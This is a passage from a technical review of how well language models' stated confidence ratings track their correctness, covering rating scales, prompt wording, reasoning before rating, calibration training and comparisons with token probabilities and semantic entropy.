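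These figures don't fit the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. The shares in the table imply that about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones got a rating of 100. Any right and wrong answer that both got 100 are tied, so even if the ratings below 100 separated right from wrong perfectly, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.57. Calculating the limit separately for each dataset raises it to 0.64 at most. Qwen3-30B's reported AUROC of 0.74 is also too high for its shares. Some of the published numbers must therefore be wrong, though the clustering agrees with other studies.

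For two of the models, Dai and Wang also examined the probabilities of the tokens the model could have given as its rating. Multiples of five accounted for 92% to 94% of the probability among the most likely tokens on the 0–100 scale, and 67% to 70% on a 0–20 scale. They attribute the clustering to the frequency of round numbers in training text, though rounding the estimates would produce the same pattern. Part of the drop on the 0–20 scale occurs because 90% and 95% become 18 and 19, which are not multiples of five.

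Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the practical effects of this clustering. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it used eight distinct ratings: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. On three other classification tasks, it used 11 or 12. If someone wants the accepted film-review classifications to be at least 98% accurate, discarding the least confident 23.6% falls just short, at 97.9%. The next available cut-off discards 39.7%, because so many reviews share one rating.

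The probabilities a model assigns to each digit can be used to compute a finer rating. If a model writes "95" but gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the expected value is 92 (assuming that the second digit is certainly 5). This turned the eight distinct ratings on the film reviews into 630, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers. Averaged over the four tasks, though, the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Rounding makes it hard to choose a cut-off, but most of the ratings' weakness at separating right answers from wrong ones must have another cause.

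### Finer, narrower and irregular scales

Dai and Wang tested five scales that ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They then raised the lower limit of the 0–100 scale to 20, 40 or 60, and finally tried irregular ranges such as 0–73, 14–86 and 3–38. Before comparing the results, they converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1.

Their main measure is metacognitive efficiency, which comes from psychology. It compares how much information the confidence ratings contain with how much the person or model had when answering. A value of 1 means that the ratings use all of that information, and a lower value means that some of it is lost. Their figures for six of the scales are:

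| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

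The 0–20 scale did best for every model, including a seventh, Llama 3 8B, added for this comparison. For GPT-5.2, the gain over 0–100 was only 0.03. It stayed at 0.03 with more random sampling, a prompt to play a well-calibrated forecaster, or a reversed scale on which low numbers meant certainty. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the scale affected the ratings and not the answers.

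Raising the lower limit of the rating scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the efficiency of every model. The models' ratings also bunched even more tightly with the limit at 60. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings spanned about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 points on the 60–100 scale.

On the 3–38 scale, 58% to 68% of the ratings were still multiples of five. Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the permitted range in 21% of its replies, and GPT-5.2 did so in 9%. Even changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the efficiency of all six models by 0.02 each, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. The uniformity of the drop is surprising, given that their error margins for similar comparisons were about ±0.03.

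### Checking the efficiency measure

The standard way to compute metacognitive efficiency starts with a task that has two possible answers. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, for example, people judged whether a target was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. A hit is a clockwise target that the person reports as clockwise, and a false alarm is a counterclockwise target that the person reports as clockwise. Sensitivity to the tilt, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

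d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) defines a second quantity, meta-d′, as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to generate the observed confidence ratings. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. If a person's d′ is 2 but an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 could have produced the same ratings, the efficiency is 0.5. The two quantities must be calculated from different data, d′ from the answers and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings that accompanied them.

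In Dai and Wang's paper, both come from the confidence ratings. With *c* for confidence and *t* for a cut-off, their formulas amount to:

d′ = z(share of right answers with c > t) − z(share of wrong answers with c > t)

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers with c > t) − z(share of wrong answers with c > t)

Dai and Wang's formulas for meta-d′ and d′ differ only in the cut-off. For meta-d′ it is 0.9 or 0.95, and for d′ it is "the model's own Type-1 decision criterion", which they do not define. If both formulas used the same cut-off, the efficiency would always be 1. Dai and Wang cite the standard method and mention one of its steps, so their calculations may differ from the printed formulas. But the standard method wouldn't suit their tasks either, because it requires a choice between two fixed alternatives, which maths problems and four-option questions don't involve.

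Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes the same problem in his own earlier work, where he used token confidence to compute the ratio for models answering trivia questions. He then realised that both parts of the ratio came from a single table of confidence and correctness, which keeps it near 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. The remaining differences between models almost perfectly followed the shape of their confidence distributions, so he replaced the measure.

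Dai and Wang's efficiency ratios are not all near 1, but they hardly adjust for how well each model did the task, although that is their purpose. Dividing each model's meta-d′ on the 0–100 scale by its reported efficiency gives the d′ they must have used, which is between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models. But the models' accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, which in an unbiased two-choice task would correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.8.

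The remaining measure is meta-d′ as printed, which shows how well one cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2's score rose from 1.84 on the 0–100 scale to 1.92 on the 0–20 scale. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the cut-off falls in a different place among the ratings the models use most. Ratings from 91 to 100 are above the 0.9 cut-off on the 0–100 scale, but only a rating of 10 is above it on the 0–10 scale. A model that consistently states a confidence of about 95% could therefore fall on either side of the cut-off, depending on the scale. AUROC avoids cut-offs, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

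The evidence from calibration is no stronger. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale when answers were grouped into equal ranges of confidence. When each group held the same number of answers, the figures were 0.051 and 0.048, so the 0–20 scale's advantage almost disappeared.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a 0–9 scale with a 0–100 scale and found almost no difference in how accuracy rose as they discarded the least confident answers. This fits Dai and Wang's averages of 0.77 for 0–10 and 0.76 for 0–100. The 0–20 scale may still have a small advantage, but this should be tested with a sounder measure.

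### Rewording the request

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) varied the words as well as the numbers. They tested 11 models with at least 7 billion parameters on four sets of short factual questions. Each model answered first and rated its answer in a separate step, so the researchers could reword the requests for an answer and for a rating independently.

The request for an answer had ten versions, such as "Answer the question as short as possible" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". The request for a rating had seven. Three were requests for the probability that the answer was correct, on scales of 0–1, 0–100% and 0–10. Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered thirteen phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", either as a plain list or as lettered options.

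Their robustness score measures how little the rating changes between versions:

Robustness = 1 − average over questions of (standard deviation of the ratings for one question)

A score of 1 means that the rating never changes. Because ratings lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the lowest possible score is 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a rating.

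The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model's input was almost the same each time it gave a rating. The calculation includes only the versions that led to an equivalent answer, and the request for a rating never changed. The score of 0.913 comes from the real test of wording and corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.087. Some of that deviation comes from converting phrases into numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that gives 1.0 on every numerical scale and picks the strongest phrase both times still has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

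### Stable ratings that barely correlate

An audit by Ghosh and colleagues found only weak correlations between the ratings that models gave in three formats. This is compatible with a robustness of 0.913, because robustness depends on how far apart the ratings for one question are, while correlation depends on whether the questions with higher ratings in one format also have higher ratings in another.

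Suppose a model rates every answer either 0.9 or 1.0, choosing at random in each of two formats. The two ratings for a question match half the time and differ by 0.1 otherwise, so the average standard deviation is 0.025 and the robustness is 0.975, even though the correlation between the formats is zero. Ratings crowded near the top of the scale can therefore look very stable without containing any consistent information about individual questions.

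The calibration figures from Xia and colleagues suggest that the ratings were crowded near the top of the scale. If a model's ratings are nearly constant, its Brier score is roughly the square of its ECE plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For stated confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, the average ECE was 0.61 and the average Brier score was 0.59, which implies an accuracy of about 0.32 and an average rating of about 0.93. The same calculation gives average ratings of about 0.90 on Natural Questions, 0.97 on SciQ and nearly 1 on TriviaQA. These estimates are rough because they start from averages over all the models. Robustness to rewording the rating request was also higher on SciQ (0.928) and TriviaQA (0.921) than on Natural Questions (0.907) and PopQA (0.895), as we would expect if ratings were crowded.

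A more direct test is whether ratings change when the answer does. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the ratings of answers with different meanings. Stated confidence differed by 0.057 more between different answers than between equivalent ones. For P(True), the probability that the model assigns to its answer being true, the figure was 0.228. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the figure for P(True) was 0.347, against 0.231 when both were right or both wrong. For stated confidence, the figures were 0.089 and 0.084. Stated confidence was stable largely because it hardly responded to anything, including a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

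Crowding does not explain everything. In one example, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten versions of the answer request, but its stated confidence was 0 under five of them and 1 under the other five. Xia and colleagues also found that ratings on the numerical scales correlated better with each other than with the phrases, and that models of up to 32 billion parameters were the least consistent. So a model's stated confidence sometimes changes substantially with the format, which the high average robustness hides.

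### An early comparison of yes-or-no questions

Researchers were comparing such wordings before numerical ratings became the usual method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models*, wanted a model to look up passages from Wikipedia only when it needed them. They asked OpenAI's InstructGPT about questions from TruthfulQA in five ways and measured its accuracy on those it said it could answer unaided:

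| Question to the model | Accuracy when it said it could answer |
|---|---|
| Do you need additional information to answer this question? | 73.17% |
| Would you like any extra prompts to help you? | 72.32% |
| Would you like any additional clues? | 72.32% |
| Can you answer this question based on what you know? | 72.07% |
| Can you solve this question now? | 71.58% |

The wording made almost no difference, but this does not show that the model had a stable sense of what it knew. In the same study, InstructGPT answered 72.57% of the TruthfulQA test questions correctly when it reasoned step by step after seeing worked examples, which was about the same as its accuracy on the questions it said it could answer. Wang and colleagues found that asking the model directly was also a poor way to decide when to look something up. On some datasets, its replies indicated the better choice less than half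 the time. It worked better to find similar past questions and check whether looking things up had helped with them, which led to the correct decision 55% to 78% of the time.

### What a change in the rating can reveal

In the experiments that changed the scale or wording of the rating request, the model's weights stayed the same and its answers changed little or not at all, so the request must have caused the differences in the ratings. These experiments isolate the effect of the request better than comparisons of prompts that also change the reasoning or the number of guesses. Their results rule out the idea that stated confidence is a fixed internal number that the model copies into whatever format the user requests.

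These experiments compare ratings only with each other and with the correctness of the answers. Suppose a model rates an answer 95 out of 100 on one scale and 17 out of 20 (85%) on another, and similar answers are right 85% of the time. The second rating is better calibrated. But if the model's internal estimate was 0.95, the first rating reported that overconfident estimate more faithfully, and the second was accurate only because the model uses numbers differently on an unfamiliar scale. To tell which rating is closer to the internal estimate, researchers need to measure that estimate in a way that does not depend on the request for a rating.

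## Reasoning before the rating and training the rating

A model's stated confidence could be uninformative because the model has to give the number before working anything out, or because training never linked the number to the model's chance of being right. Some researchers have tested the first explanation by having models reason at length before giving a rating, which goes well beyond the step-by-step request among Yang and colleagues' seventeen prompts. Others have trained models to give better ratings.

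Reasoning before the rating could help because each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to choose the next one. Suppose a model's probabilities for the peach question are split between California and Georgia. If it answers at once, the text contains only "California" and no sign of doubt. If it reasons first, it may mention Georgia and compare the two states before settling on California. The rating can then depend on this written comparison, even if the network has no internal estimate of its own correctness.

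### Forcing a model to reason for longer

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma contrast this account with the view that a model reads its confidence from an internal estimate. They gave 270 open-ended questions, about half factual and half mathematical, to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model (one trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering). They fixed the number of reasoning tokens in advance. If the model stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they cut off the reasoning and had it give its answer and its confidence as a percentage.

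For comparison, they used a form of sampling agreement called semantic entropy. The model answered each question ten times without reasoning, and another model grouped the answers that meant the same thing. With *p*ₖ as the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

It is zero when all ten answers agree, and 0.61 when seven agree and the other three share a different answer.

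| Questions | Source of the confidence score | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Rating, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Rating after 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Rating, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | Rating after 200 tokens of reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
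| Mathematical | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy on them but raised the AUROC of its ratings from 0.66 to 0.84. The ratings were still too high. Across all questions, the average rating was about 95% for right answers and fell only to about 80% for wrong ones.

Podolak and Verma then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini read the reasoning, list the candidate answers and estimate which one DeepSeek would give. After about 3,400 tokens, the spread of these estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings. They conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to generate it by writing out alternatives.

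That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Without any reasoning, the AUROC on factual questions was still 0.66, well above chance. The rank correlation between the reader's uncertainty and DeepSeek's ratings was only 0.57, so the two scores often differed on which answers were doubtful. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and in a sample trace it wrote "My confidence is high". DeepSeek could have written an internal estimate into its reasoning this way, and the reader would have picked it up. GPT-4o mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself.

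### Reasoning models and ordinary models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. All the models received the same instructions to solve the problem step by step, assess the answer, and choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

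This count is not fully reliable. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on all six sets of questions, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. Qwen3 matters most because it can answer with or without extended reasoning using the same weights, so differences in training can't explain a gap between the two modes. But Yoon and colleagues also ran a version in which the models chose a phrase without a numerical range. There, thinking raised Qwen3's AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.710 on a harder factual set, while its accuracy rose by less than three percentage points.

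In another version, the models wrote a probability directly. Reasoning models still had higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. But on the harder factual set, three of the four reasoning models had a slightly or clearly worse ECE than their ordinary counterparts. Reasoning therefore improved the ranking of answers more consistently than the overall level of the ratings.

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it rate its answers again:

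| Reasoning shown to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, harder set | AUROC, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

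Removing the alternatives harmed calibration most, as we would expect if the rating summarises the competition between answers in the text. But the edited traces kept only the material that supported the final answer, so the model was rating a one-sided case for it. Removing the hedges made almost all the TriviaQA ratings either 95% or 65%. These ratings were too high on average but separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Phrases such as "I think" seem to lower ratings in general rather than specifically for wrong answers.

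A prompt can produce much of the same benefit. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of this exploratory reasoning in the prompts of ordinary models, AUROC and ECE improved in all six comparisons. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796, and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Qwen2.5's accuracy on the same questions did not change, but its AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784.

Adding "Wait," to reasoning that the models had already finished brought no reliable improvement. Much of the gain that Podolak and Verma found came from the first few hundred tokens, without which the model would have had little or no room to reason, so the two results may not conflict. Once a model has written out the plausible alternatives, more text may help little.

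### Asking for all the possible answers

A prompt can also request the alternatives explicitly. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, had models reason about every possible answer and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For open-ended questions, the list included "None of the above" to cover answers the model had not thought of. GPT-4.1 gave these results:

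| Request | ECE, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, open-ended | AUROC, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| Two guesses, each with a probability | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| Probabilities for all answers | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.100 | 0.718 |

Its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 0.72 on the multiple-choice questions and varied by 0.02 on the open-ended ones, so better answers do not explain the gains.

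Part of the improvement comes from scaling the ratings so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model rates California at 0.9, Georgia at 0.6 and South Carolina at 0.3. Dividing by the total of 1.8 lowers California to 0.5. If the model rates the answers to another question at 0.9 and 0.1, the top rating stays at 0.9. The division separates the two equal top ratings by taking the other answers' ratings into account. Wang, Ma and Liu tested this by dropping the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 and then dividing by the total themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, the division alone raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750 and cut its ECE from 0.223 to 0.109, so the other answers' ratings already contained useful information that the top rating lacked. On open-ended questions, where the model has to think of the other answers itself, the same division lowered the AUROC from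 0.733 to 0.674.

The method failed on olympiad mathematics, where having to produce a distribution reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 0.734 to 0.670 and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a model working through a proof or calculation arrives at one answer and has no natural list of alternatives. The uncertainty should be about whether a step is wrong, which a list of final answers does not capture. Further training removed most of the deficit.

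### Early attempts to train the rating

Training can improve ratings in two ways. The network may already have an estimate of its own correctness, and training may connect that estimate to the number it writes. Or the network may learn something new from the graded examples, such as which kinds of question it usually gets wrong and which number to write for each. The two are easy to confuse because both would produce good ratings on questions like those in the training data.

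In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to rate its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, such as additions with a certain number of digits. An easy question of a hard type therefore had a low label even if GPT-3 answered it correctly. After training on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, the model rated its answers to multiplication and division questions and to questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100?"

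The trained ratings carried over to one new kind of question but not clearly to the other. On questions with several correct answers, their Brier score was 0.220, better than a constant rating (0.341) and token confidence (0.374). On multiplication and division, they scored 0.155, no better than the constant rating (0.153) and worse than token confidence (0.104).

Lin and colleagues also put up to 50 of the training examples in GPT-3's prompt without changing its weights, and averaged over its five most probable ratings. With 50 examples, calibration was almost as good as after training. So few examples could hardly have taught GPT-3 how difficult each type of question was, which the researchers take as tentative evidence that it already held this information. But the information may have been about the questions rather than its own answers. A simple model given only the number of digits,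 the operation and the number format scored 0.297 on the questions with several answers, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.290. GPT-3 did clearly better on multiplication and division, scoring 0.127 against the simple model's 0.177.

The researchers also tried words as ratings. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", so the ordinary meaning of the labels did not help. GPT-3 had therefore learned, at least in part, an arbitrary mapping from questions to labels.

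### A failed prediction and a later rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered his hypotheses and stopping rules before training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Before training, 97.7% of the model's confidence ratings were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC on 1,000 trivia questions was 0.554. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.805 on the same questions, which suggests that the model had information that its ratings didn't reflect.

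Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each and converted the number of right answers for each question into a target rating, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He predicted that training on these targets would raise the AUROC. Following his registered plan, he kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, so his rules called for stopping the study.

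The filter explains the failure because it removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, and left 1,107 that mostly had a target of 95%. A model trained on those examples can do well by writing "95%" every time. In an unplanned run, Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, the AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each question with the right target and not just on seeing varied numbers.

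The rescued model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Of the answers it rated at 5%, 22.3% were right, and of those it rated at 95%, 77.1% were right. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but both ratings were about 18 percentage points too extreme. Its accuracy, 49.7%, was again lower than before training, so it was also rating a different set of answers.

The training targets were based on how many of the model's ten sampled answers were right, so computing them required an answer key. Cacioli describes the training as compressing the model's agreement with itself into a single rating, but a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would agree with itself perfectly and have a target of 5%. The AUROC of 0.999 that he reports for the ten samples also depends on the answer key, so sampling could not reach it in use, when nobody knows which answers are right. The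 study shows that a small model can learn to predict its correctness on new trivia questions. It doesn't show whether the model learned to report the information that the probe had found or learned which trivia topics it tends to get wrong. On MMLU's academic questions, which were not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

### Why a few favourite ratings hamper reinforcement learning

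Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own replies and makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. A common reward for stated confidence combines correctness with the Brier score:

Reward = z − (c − z)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.90 when *c* is 0.95 and −0.12 when *c* is 0.35, so the model should learn to state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

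But the model can only learn from ratings that it actually gives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent models rated fewer than 5% of their replies below 0.5, even though many were wrong. They show that the pressure to change the probability πᵢ of stating rating *i* is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for that rating and *ū* is the average over the ratings the model gives. Suppose a model is right 35% of the time on some kind of question but states 0.95 in 99% of its replies and 0.35 in the other 1%. The pressure towards 0.35 is about 0.0036. If it used the two ratings equally often, the pressure would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong. With eight replies to a question, as in their experiments, there is only an 8% chance that 0.35 appears at all.

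In training runs with three such methods, ECE improved but AUROC worsened, falling from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Wang, Luo and colleagues conclude that the models merely moved between a few high ratings to match their average accuracy. Their final test results were better, with reinforcement learning alone raising Qwen3-8B's average AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824, so the models' preference for a few ratings slowed the learning but did not prevent it.

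Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B answered each of about 37,000 mathematics questions 50 times. The target rating for each reply was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the reply's own correctness, counted as 1 or 0. If 20 of the 50 replies are right, the target is 0.70 for a right reply and 0.20 for a wrong one, and the average over all 50 equals the success rate of 0.40. The researchers selected 349 replies for each of 100 target values so that the model would practise using the whole scale. It learned ratings from all of these replies but reasoning only from the right ones.

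| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination worked best, and the researchers found similar gains with four other reinforcement learning methods. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error on subjects outside its training data, but it made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to give lower and more varied ratings, but not a general way to recognise its mistakes. On GSM8K's easy school problems, where the model was right 95% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306 because it now rated many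 right answers far too low. Reinforcement learning afterwards corrected this.

### Recent calibration figures

The same study prompted Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from 2026, to give its confidence "expressed as a decimal between 0 and 1" after its reasoning and answer. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's ECE ranged from 0.078 on a standard set of mathematics problems to 0.383 on open factual questions. When CalibSFT preceded reinforcement learning, these figures were 0.053 and 0.228. These results come from a small model trained specifically to rate its answers, and may not generalize to the largest commercial models.

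For those models, the best-known public test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for it, uses each model's stated confidence to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same groups of answers. The 100-answer example from the first section has an ECE of 0.12 and an RMS error of 0.15. Like the ECE, the RMS error can fall because a model gets more questions right, so a newer model's lower error on this exam does not show that it judges its own answers better.

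### What trained ratings track

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. The trained confidence followed the models' actual accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects it followed how strongly they favoured one option, whether or not that option was right.

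Confidence began to follow the concentration of answers early in training, including on new datasets. It began to follow accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data. Because the first ability appeared quickly and carried over to unfamiliar subjects, it probably uses information the network already had, while the second looks more like a new mapping from questions to numbers.

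This would explain why CalibSFT and Cacioli's training separated right answers from wrong ones much better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones. It also suggests a limit to what training can bring out, because how strongly a model favours an answer helps identify mistakes when it favours wrong answers only weakly, but not when it consistently prefers the same wrong answer. If Yax and colleagues are right, a model that has absorbed a common misconception will keep rating that answer highly when the subject is outside the data used to train its ratings.

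## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities and repeated answers

So far, the main test of stated confidence has been whether it matches the correctness of the answers. To learn whether it reports an internal estimate, researchers also compare it with scores that don't require the model to describe itself, mainly token confidence and sampling agreement. If all these scores reflect one estimate, they should rank a model's answers in roughly the same order, even if one is consistently higher than the others.

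Stated confidence can match token probabilities or the consistency of repeated answers even when the two scores have no shared internal source, because hard questions tend to lower both. The scores can also differ despite a shared source, if one of them is noisy or depends on something irrelevant, such as the phrasing of the answer.

### Calculating token confidence

Let *x* be the text before the answer and t₁ to t_N the tokens of the answer. Token confidence, adjusted for length, is

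token confidence = exp( (1/N) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Token confidence is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the token confidence is the cube root, about 0.71. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this adjustment for answer length has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

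A more serious problem is that token probabilities depend on the model's wording as well as its answer. A model fully confident that California grows the most peaches might begin half of its replies with "California" and half with "The", which gives the token "California" a probability of only 0.5. The formula also includes the prompt, *x*, so the same answer can get a different score after a different prompt.

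### Agreement in meaning

Semantic entropy, which Podolak and Verma compared with DeepSeek's ratings, groups answers that mean the same thing, so that different wordings of one answer are not counted as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used another language model to judge whether two answers implied each other. They also gave this model the question, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about the capital of France. A new answer joins an existing group if the implication holds in both directions, and otherwise starts a new group.

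Suppose the ten answers to the peach question are "California" four times, "It's California" three times and "Georgia" three times. Their entropy is 1.09 when they are grouped by exact wording, and 0.61 when they are grouped by meaning, which gives one group of seven and one of three. The researchers can calculate each group's share by counting its answers, as here, or by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to them. Both methods performed about equally well.

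Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True) with solved examples in the prompt. Grouping answers by meaning still requires judgement. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted these as different answers and wrongly classed the model as uncertain.

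### The same answers after different prompts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much token confidence depends on the text before the answer. They used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU), which makes 20 combinations. The models answered in their own words, without seeing any options.

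Each model first replied to Tian and colleagues' request for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. From then on, Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the mark of right or wrong fixed. They placed the same guess after several different texts and, each time, computed the token confidence that the model assigned to it. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the results were:

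| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| A request for a short guess only, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in every row, since neither the ratings nor the answers changed. Stated confidence would look much better than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones if token confidence were computed after the bare question, but it would look worse if the original prompt were used. The better signal switched in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of these the 95% intervals supported a clear winner both times.

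There were also eight clear switches in calibration, which the averages hide. The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308). But token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt gives better-calibrated token confidence therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are. For example, an average token confidence of 0.15 is closer than 0.73 to the accuracy of a model that gets 40% of its answers right, but 0.73 is closer if the model gets 60% right.

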